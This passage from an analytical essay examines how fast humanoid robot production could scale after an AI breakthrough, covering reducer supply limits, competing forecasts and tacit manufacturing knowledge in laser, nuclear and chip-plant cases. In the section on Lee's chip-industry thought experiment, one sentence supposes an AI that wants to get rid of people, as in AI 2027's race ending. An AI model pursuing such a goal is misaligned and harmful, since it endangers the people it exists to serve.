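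RoboFab is a weak basis for this because it makes only 150 to 500 robots a year. Nexithon Technologies says Agility reported no robot sales in the first half of 2026. Agility plans 500 workers at RoboFab, and the same number per square foot would mean nearly 800,000 workers in total. Epoch AI, which expects larger factories to need fewer workers per square foot, estimates a lower total. But even 800,000 is under half a percent of the American workforce, so finding workers probably wouldn't be what holds production back.

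### The gearing in the joints

Epoch AI also listed the parts of a fairly simple humanoid and calculated how many robots the world's current output of each part could supply if nobody else bought any. Cameras, batteries and bearings are no problem. There are enough servo motors for about 4.5 million robots a year, and enough torque sensors for 1.25 million. Precision reducers, the gearboxes in the joints, run out first. For each type, the ceiling is the world's yearly output divided by the number in each robot:

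| Type of reducer | Typical place | World output a year | Number per robot | Robots a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | Thighs | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | Elbows | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | Wrists | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

Every robot needs all three types, so the lowest limit applies. A limit of 500,000 robots a year is about 30 times 2025 output, but only about eight times the rate at which manufacturers shipped humanoids in the third quarter of 2026. If shipments doubled every six months, they would reach the limit in about a year and a half.

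The practical limit is lower because other machines use the same reducers. Industrial robots are a large market for them, and China's output of industrial robots rose 29% in the first nine months of 2026, according to 24 Chasa's *Акциите на китайския производител на роботи Unitree поскъпнаха с над 16%* (2026). If humanoid makers could buy only a quarter of the world's reducers, they could build at most 125,000 robots a year, about twice the latest rate.

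Replacing one type of reducer with another could raise the limit on production a little. But even if all three types were interchangeable, 17 million reducers at 22 per robot would supply only about 770,000 robots. Using fewer reducers per robot would help more, for example by putting the robot on wheels and giving it pincers. Better hands make the shortage worse. Epoch AI notes that Tesla's current hand has about 50 actuators, and that designs like this could triple the number of reducers in a robot. If the extra 44 were all strain wave gears, current output would supply only about 214,000 robots. The gearless muscles that ARIA funds would avoid this shortage if they worked well enough.

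Reducer makers can expand, however. Reducers must be accurate to thousandths of a millimetre, but they are much easier to make than chips and don't need clean rooms. Chinese suppliers are already investing heavily. Epoch AI expects current plans to at least double reducer output by 2028 and quadruple it by 2030. It considers a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible after a demand shock, which would be enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

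### The forecast for the end of 2030

Epoch AI's forecast combines the two limits. If the shock came at the end of 2027, manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building factories and expanding the supply of parts, which leaves about two years of full-speed production. By the end of 2030:

- 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable.
- 5 to 10 million is plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and new factories open on schedule.
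- More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well, and probably robots with simple hands.

These figures are yearly production rates at the end of the period, not the number of robots in use. If output grew steadily from 200,000 a year to 5 or 10 million, manufacturers would have made roughly 4 to 8 million humanoids in total by then. Even if all of them went to the United States, they would equal less than 5% of its workforce.

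The dates also depend on when the shock happens, and the robots that would cause it don't exist yet. In a separate report, Epoch AI found that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. It considers transfer to new tasks and settings a bigger obstacle than speed, since a robot can work 20 hours a day and few demonstrations show such transfer. If that problem takes until 2032 to solve, the forecast moves to 2035.

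### Comparison with faster forecasts

*AI 2027* has manufacturers making a million robots a month by the middle of 2028, about a year after AGI. That is 12 million a year, slightly above Epoch AI's "plausible" range, and it comes about two years sooner after the breakthrough than Epoch AI projects. Converting car factories explains part of the difference, but converted factories still need parts. If the first 100,000 robots a month were humanoids like the one Epoch AI describes, they would need more than twice the reducers the world now makes. Many of the scenario's robots are simpler machines, so the shortage might be smaller. Daniel Kokotajlo and Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, also contributed to Epoch AI's work. Kokotajlo gave comments, and Dean contributed ideas behind the parts inventory. The disagreement is largely about what superintelligent managers could do, which Epoch AI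 set aside.

Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 2* studies the whole economy instead of the robot industry. Using American data on 71 industries, he assumes that robots and AIs can already replace every worker, then calculates the fastest route to an economy that mostly builds more of itself while consumption stays at today's level. The United States makes too little machinery and metal for rapid growth, so those industries have to expand first. Binder measures the economy's size by its energy output, which doubles in 2.4 years if all equipment runs day and night. If new plants also take six months to start producing and half of national income goes into investment, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the next 2.3.

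In this model the robot population passes 20 million around the fourth year. Binder finds this broadly consistent with Epoch AI's figure of 5 to 15 million a year. That compares a total with a yearly rate, but the figures are still consistent when both are totals. If growth in Epoch AI's plausible case continued for a fourth year, manufacturers would have made about 13 to 28 million robots in total.

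The two analyses disagree about what would hold production back. Binder concludes that making robots is a minor problem compared with producing energy and raw materials. But his model measures each industry's output in dollars and assumes that machinery capacity can make a tractor or a robot's elbow gear equally well, so it cannot show a shortage of one type of gear. His result is therefore better evidence about the later years, when reducer makers have had time to expand, than about the early ones. His assumed delay of about six months for a new plant also suits China better than the United States, even though his data come from the United States.

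The larger uncertainty is whether any of this will happen. A person who shared a podcast interview with Binder (Moorhouse 2026, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*) on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but does very little to establish how likely it is. Epoch AI's forecast also starts from a demand shock without estimating its probability.

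### What Epoch AI leaves out

An AI directing the work would speed up production from the start, since it could coordinate suppliers and find faults on a new line. Even a gain far smaller than Forethought's tenfold estimate would matter. In Epoch AI's plausible case, output grows three- or fourfold a year, so opening every factory three months earlier would raise the production rate at the end of 2030 by about a third.

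Robots that build robots would also speed up production, but later, because manufacturers first need many capable robots. *Robotics startup plans to build 10,000 home robots in California* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that humanoids don't yet help to build humanoids at the factory of the household robot maker 1X, though the company's founder calls this the long-term goal. Epoch AI estimates that labour is a small part of the problem, so the main gain would probably come from faster construction and from parts factories that run all night.

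In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd (2025) assumes that a humanoid costs $100,000 and that the cost falls by 20% each time output doubles. At that rate, raising output from 10,000 robots a year to 10 million would cut the cost to about $11,000. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay guessed that manufacturers would make a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence. With today's designs, that would take about 2,000 times the current supply of planetary and cycloidal reducers. None of the historical cases shows growth close to that fast, so the guess depends on the AI finding a very different way to make robots.

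Epoch AI also treats the world's parts as a single supply available to any manufacturer, which leaves out some things that would slow production. Chinese companies shipped 97% of humanoids in the first half of 2026, and much of the supply chain is in China. *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026) lists limits on Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets among the problems facing Tesla's robot. If the United States and China were racing, as in *AI 2027*, American factories might lose access to Chinese parts when they needed them most.

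### Promises and output

Well-funded manufacturers have been trying to expand for several years, and the results differ sharply between countries. The Chinese company Unitree shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025. Its 26.1% share of Counterpoint's third-quarter total comes to about 4,200 robots. Its rival AgiBot had made 20,000 by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

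American companies have mostly produced far fewer than they promised. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* collected several of their earlier targets, and DonanımHaber's *Tesla, insansı robotu Optimus için seri üretim bantları kurmaya başladı* reported that Tesla had cut its target for 2025. The table compares those targets with what the companies had reported by late 2026:

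| Company | Earlier targets | Reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 5,000 in 2025, later cut to 2,000; at least 50,000 in 2026 | Production lines started by October, with no figure for output |
| Figure | A path to 100,000 robots by 2029 | Over 350 delivered by spring |
| 1X | Over 10,000 in the first year | Factory opened in April, with first customer deliveries planned for 2026 |
| Agility | Hundreds in 2025, from a factory able to make over 10,000 a year | No robot sales in the first half, and an order for 1,000 to ship in 2027 |

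A factory's stated capacity can exceed its actual output. Figure announced that it had gone from making one robot a day to one an hour, a 24-fold increase. But DonanımHaber's *Figure AI, saat başı 1 insansı robot üretmeye başladı* reports that the company planned to make 55 robots that week, not the 168 it would make at one an hour if the line never stopped. At that pace it would make about 2,900 a year, about a quarter of its 12,000 target. Figure did make progress in manufacturing, though. El Español's *Estados Unidos marca las normas* (2026) explains that it redesigned its parts for moulding and casting, so some that used to take a week now take less than 20 seconds.

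The five largest sellers in Counterpoint's third-quarter count are all Chinese, and the fifth had about 5% of the market, or 800 robots. If the count is complete, each of the American companies shipped fewer than that. 1X says it sold its entire first year's output, over 10,000 robots, in five days, and it plans capacity for more than 100,000 a year by the end of 2027. But buyers ordered those robots before any customer had used one at home, so the orders are weak evidence that the robots are useful.

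Tesla has spent years developing its humanoid robot, though it removed the old car lines to make room for production in only 46 days. The new line is designed for a million robots a year. But according to Tesla Mag's *Optimus*, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, expects to need at least a year to reach 20,000 robots a week, and the company plans its first deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027. Musk says Tesla still has to sort out about 10,000 parts and production steps, and its managers call the hand the hardest part to get right. He hopes to fix the remaining problems with the robot's design, reliability and working life by the end of 2027.

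In October 2026 JPMorgan raised its forecast for Unitree's humanoid sales in 2028 from 41,000 to 111,000, according to UDN's *上市後首份季報 宇樹科技第3季淨利潤年降17.3%* (2026). The bank also raised Unitree's expected share of the world market from 8% to 21%, so the implied world total stayed at a little over 500,000. Today's reducer supply could support almost exactly that many humanoids, but reducer makers also have other customers, so they would need to expand by 2028 to meet even this forecast.

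## Unwritten know-how in manufacturing: the chip plant example

A company that wanted to make ten times as many robot gearboxes could buy more grinding machines, but it would also need people who know how to get good parts out of them. Much of what those people know isn't in any manual. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge and wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". If manufacturing depends on this kind of knowledge, an AI that had read everything ever published might still be unable to run a factory. This objection is strongest for chip plants, which are extremely complicated and make the chips that both robots and AI need.

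### Lasers that worked after a visit

The sociologist Harry Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how seven British laboratories learned to build a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the laser in 1970. The equipment cost £2,000 at most, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could make another in a few days. Several of the people Collins spoke to had tried to build one using written sources alone, but none had succeeded. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had a working laser.

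In the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins explains one reason a laser built from a circuit diagram can fail. The diagram shows a capacitor connected to the laser's top electrode. The capacitor is heavy, so someone working from the diagram naturally puts it on the bench. The wire is then too long, which slows the electrical pulse, and the laser fails. Someone who had seen a working laser would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

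Even the experts didn't always know what mattered. One laboratory that had the laser working described the shape of its electrodes with equations and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A second laboratory tried to follow this advice and gave up on making the electrodes. A third filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

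Scientists kept some of the missing information from their competitors, so it was not tacit. They answered visitors' questions without volunteering anything, and one admitted to telling the truth "but not the whole truth". An AI would have to solve each of these problems differently. A photograph would reveal the metal frame, and cheap experiments would show that banister rail works, but learning the secrets would require the scientists' cooperation.

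Know-how can take a long time to spread without personal contact. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes Russian measurements of how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating. Western physicists took about twenty years to reproduce them, though they spent only some of those years trying. They succeeded after a group from Glasgow visited Moscow and one of the Russians came to Glasgow. The Russians hung the crystal from a silk thread greased with pig fat, and the exact method was too subtle to describe.

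### Copying the atomic bomb

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that tacit knowledge is also crucial to designing nuclear weapons. Some of the best physicists in the world expected the design to be easy. According to a version of the study in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, Robert Oppenheimer, who went on to direct the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote in 1942 that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years after the laboratory was first planned, it had about 3,000 technical staff. Many worked on practical problems that the physicists had underestimated, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles.

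MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of weapons laboratories. By the 1980s designers had programs of up to a million lines and the fastest computers available, but they still regarded a prediction within 25% of the measured explosive energy as pretty good. They relied on judgement built up from tests. A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer had tried to put everything into a classified textbook and failed.

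Other countries had trouble copying the American atomic bomb even from good descriptions. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed account of the design. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that the Soviet copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. The comparison exaggerates the role of know-how, because the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war. Britain took longer than the Americans too, although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. One possible reason is that a few people cannot carry the know-how of an organisation of thousands.

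MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if nobody designed nuclear weapons for about two generations, the knowledge might vanish and have to be reinvented. But they list reasons why reinvention could be easier than the original work. Later designers would know that a bomb is possible and roughly how hard it is to build, related industries would preserve some of the skills, and a crude design might be enough.

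### TSMC's move to Arizona

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips for Nvidia and Apple, has recently had to transfer this kind of knowledge overseas. A chip plant, or fab, builds circuits on silicon discs called wafers, and a fault at almost any step can ruin a chip. The share of chips that work is called the yield. If a process had 1,000 steps and each left 99.9% of the chips intact, the yield would be only about 37%. At 99.99% per step, it would be about 90%. Much of a fab's know-how is about finding and removing these tiny losses.

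TSMC announced its Arizona project in 2020 and planned to start production there in 2024. In July 2023 its chairman, Mark Liu, postponed the start to 2025, blaming a shortage of workers skilled at installing chipmaking equipment. TSMC sent experienced technicians from Taiwan to train local workers, and it had already sent American recruits to Taiwan for training. Local building unions disputed his explanation and opposed visas for the Taiwanese workers.

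The delay was short. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Arizona project proceeds well but faces water, labor challenges* (2026) reports that mass production began in the fourth quarter of 2024 and that the site made a profit of about $514 million in 2025. TSMC told a Taiwanese official that it was surprised by how smoothly the first fab's trial run had gone. The Business Times' *TSMC eyes smaller tech gap between US and Taiwan chipmaking fabs* reports that by January 2026 the Arizona fab's yields were comparable to those in Taiwan. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Kumamoto unit fab swings to profit in Q1* reports that the Arizona site earned more in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2025.

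Missing know-how explains only part of TSMC's trouble in the United States. In 2023 it lacked people skilled at installing equipment, not engineers to tune the process afterwards. By May 2026 its worries included water, electricity and complicated state regulations, none of which an AI could solve by learning to make chips. It also had difficulty getting visas for overseas hires, which is partly a know-how problem because those hires may have the skills it needs. Investors also worry about the effect of overseas plants on profits, even as TSMC adds $100 billion to its American plans (Chen, 2026, *TSMC weighs margin hit against long-term AI payoff in US push*).

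TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said in January 2026 that the newest processes stay in Taiwan until they are stable. He expects bringing a new process into mass production abroad to take at least a year, even if TSMC speeds up the transfer. The schedule for the second Arizona fab is similar. Equipment starts moving in during the fourth quarter of 2026 (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*), and mass production should begin in the second half of 2027, leaving roughly a year to install the machines, tune them and run trials. An AI with all of TSMC's know-how could shorten that period, but the building and the machines would still take time.

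Arizona is a favourable case, however. TSMC employed the experts and wanted the transfer to succeed, and its first fab there uses a process it had already been running in Taiwan. So Arizona shows that tacit knowledge can move fairly quickly when the people who have it move too, but it doesn't tell us much about how an AI would manage without them.

### If the staff disappeared

Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, raised this harder case in his Asterisk debate with Ajeya Cotra about AI that could sustain itself without people. He imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but their machines and textbooks remained. He thought the rest of humanity would quite possibly need decades to restart the chip plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings prevent a particular fault on a particular machine.

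Lee's median estimate for the arrival of self-sufficient AI is 50 years. He gives it less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 10 to 20% chance of never arriving. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not arrive within ten years. They disagree mostly about robots. Lee expects that after someone builds a prototype as capable as a person, it would take 10 to 20 years to produce hundreds of millions of cheap, easily repaired copies. He raised tacit knowledge as one further factor, so his 50 years is not an estimate of how long unwritten know-how would hold an AI back. He said he did not know the chip industry well enough to have a strong view.

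Cotra replied that companies will already have trained AI systems on the know-how, because automating a skilled fab worker's job is profitable. Cotra also argued that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee questioned the first reply because he suspected that fabs had already automated most routine tasks, leaving people mainly to fix machines, and he doubted that saving their wages would be hugely profitable. Clara Collier, who moderated, answered that a shortage of trained people limits how fast companies can build new plants. Cotra added that AI companies were already straining TSMC's capacity. Lee agreed that more fabs would be profitable, but wondered whether the main obstacle was the physical work or the Taiwanese experts' unwritten expertise. He suspected it was the expertise. If so, companies have a strong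 reason to capture it, because opening a fab a year earlier could be worth far more than a few thousand salaries.

Cotra's argument is weaker for the many small suppliers behind a fab. Collier pointed out that companies have less incentive to train an AI on each of their specialised processes, and Cotra replied that general-purpose robots would probably do this work. That reply is reasonable in a forecast of self-sufficient AI, but it cannot support the claim that AI would quickly solve robotics, because it depends on robotics already being solved.

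Lee's thought experiment is also harsher than the situation a newly built AGI would face, because the fab workers would still be at their machines and the AI could watch them and ask questions. His scenario matters most for an AI that wanted to get rid of people, as in the race ending of *AI 2027*, because that AI would first have to learn what the workers know.

### What an AI could learn on the factory floor

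In 2014 the economist David Autor coined the term "Polanyi's paradox" for the difficulty of automating skills that people cannot put into words. Neural networks avoid much of this difficulty by learning from examples, so an AI might learn to spot a failing pump from its vibrations even if no technician could describe the sound. A company could then copy the trained AI to every plant it owns, whereas each new weapons designer needed five to ten years of training.

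But the AI would need access to the plant's records and workers. TSMC and Taiwanese officials have said that the company will keep its best technology in Taiwan, so a foreign laboratory's AI probably would not get the newest process logs. Workers might also withhold what they know if they thought they were training their replacement. The physicists Collins studied were guarded with rivals even though much less was at stake.

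The records also contain only what somebody thought worth measuring. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory realised that another group's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, which everyone had thought unimportant. He could tell only because he had seen something similar before. An AI could ask for more sensors, but it would first have to suspect that the data were incomplete.

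After that, it would have to experiment. Suppose a wafer takes twelve weeks to pass through a fab and engineers need two more weeks to study the results and choose a change. An AI that did the engineers' part instantly would cut each round from fourteen weeks to twelve, making it only 1.17 times as fast. Testing a short stretch of the process is much faster. If that takes two weeks, each round would be seven times as fast as the original fourteen-week round. But some faults come from interactions between distant steps, and engineers may see them only on finished wafers.

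There is little public evidence from 2025 or 2026 that AI is capturing unwritten manufacturing know-how. Cotra offered arguments but no measurements, and wished someone would work out how automated TSMC's plants are today. The closest evidence comes from robot projects such as Generalist's and SimEX, which involve folding boxes and scanning barcodes, much easier tasks than maintaining the yield of a thousand-step process.

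### How long the delay might be

None of these cases shows that tacit knowledge can permanently block a determined group. Collins himself accepted that someone could reinvent the laser without reading about it. In his later work, according to a review by Taber, Collins makes the stronger claim that some tacit knowledge belongs to society as a whole, and that this explains why people can interpret social situations in ways machines cannot. Even if he is right, this kind of knowledge matters more for running a company than for tuning an etching machine.

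The length of the delay depends mainly on whether the skilled workers are available. If they stay and cooperate, the Arizona plant suggests a delay of about a year for each transfer of a new process, and less once an AI has learned the process and can be copied. Cotra's forecast requires something like this, since even the physical work has to be automated within ten years. If the workers are gone or refuse to help, the Soviet bomb suggests several years for a top-priority project, and Lee's guess for the entire chip industry is decades. The delay could be shorter than the bomb suggests, because an AI could run far more experiments in parallel than the Soviet physicists did, or longer, because the chip industry depends on many more suppliers, each with its own secrets.

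Robot factories would probably face a shorter delay than chip plants. Gearboxes are easier to make than chips, and the chips that control a robot's motors can be made with older processes. TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, Japan, which uses older processes to make chips for cars and industry, began mass production at the end of 2024 and made its first quarterly profit in early 2026. However, the large AI models that might direct the robots run on advanced chips, whose production is the hardest to move.
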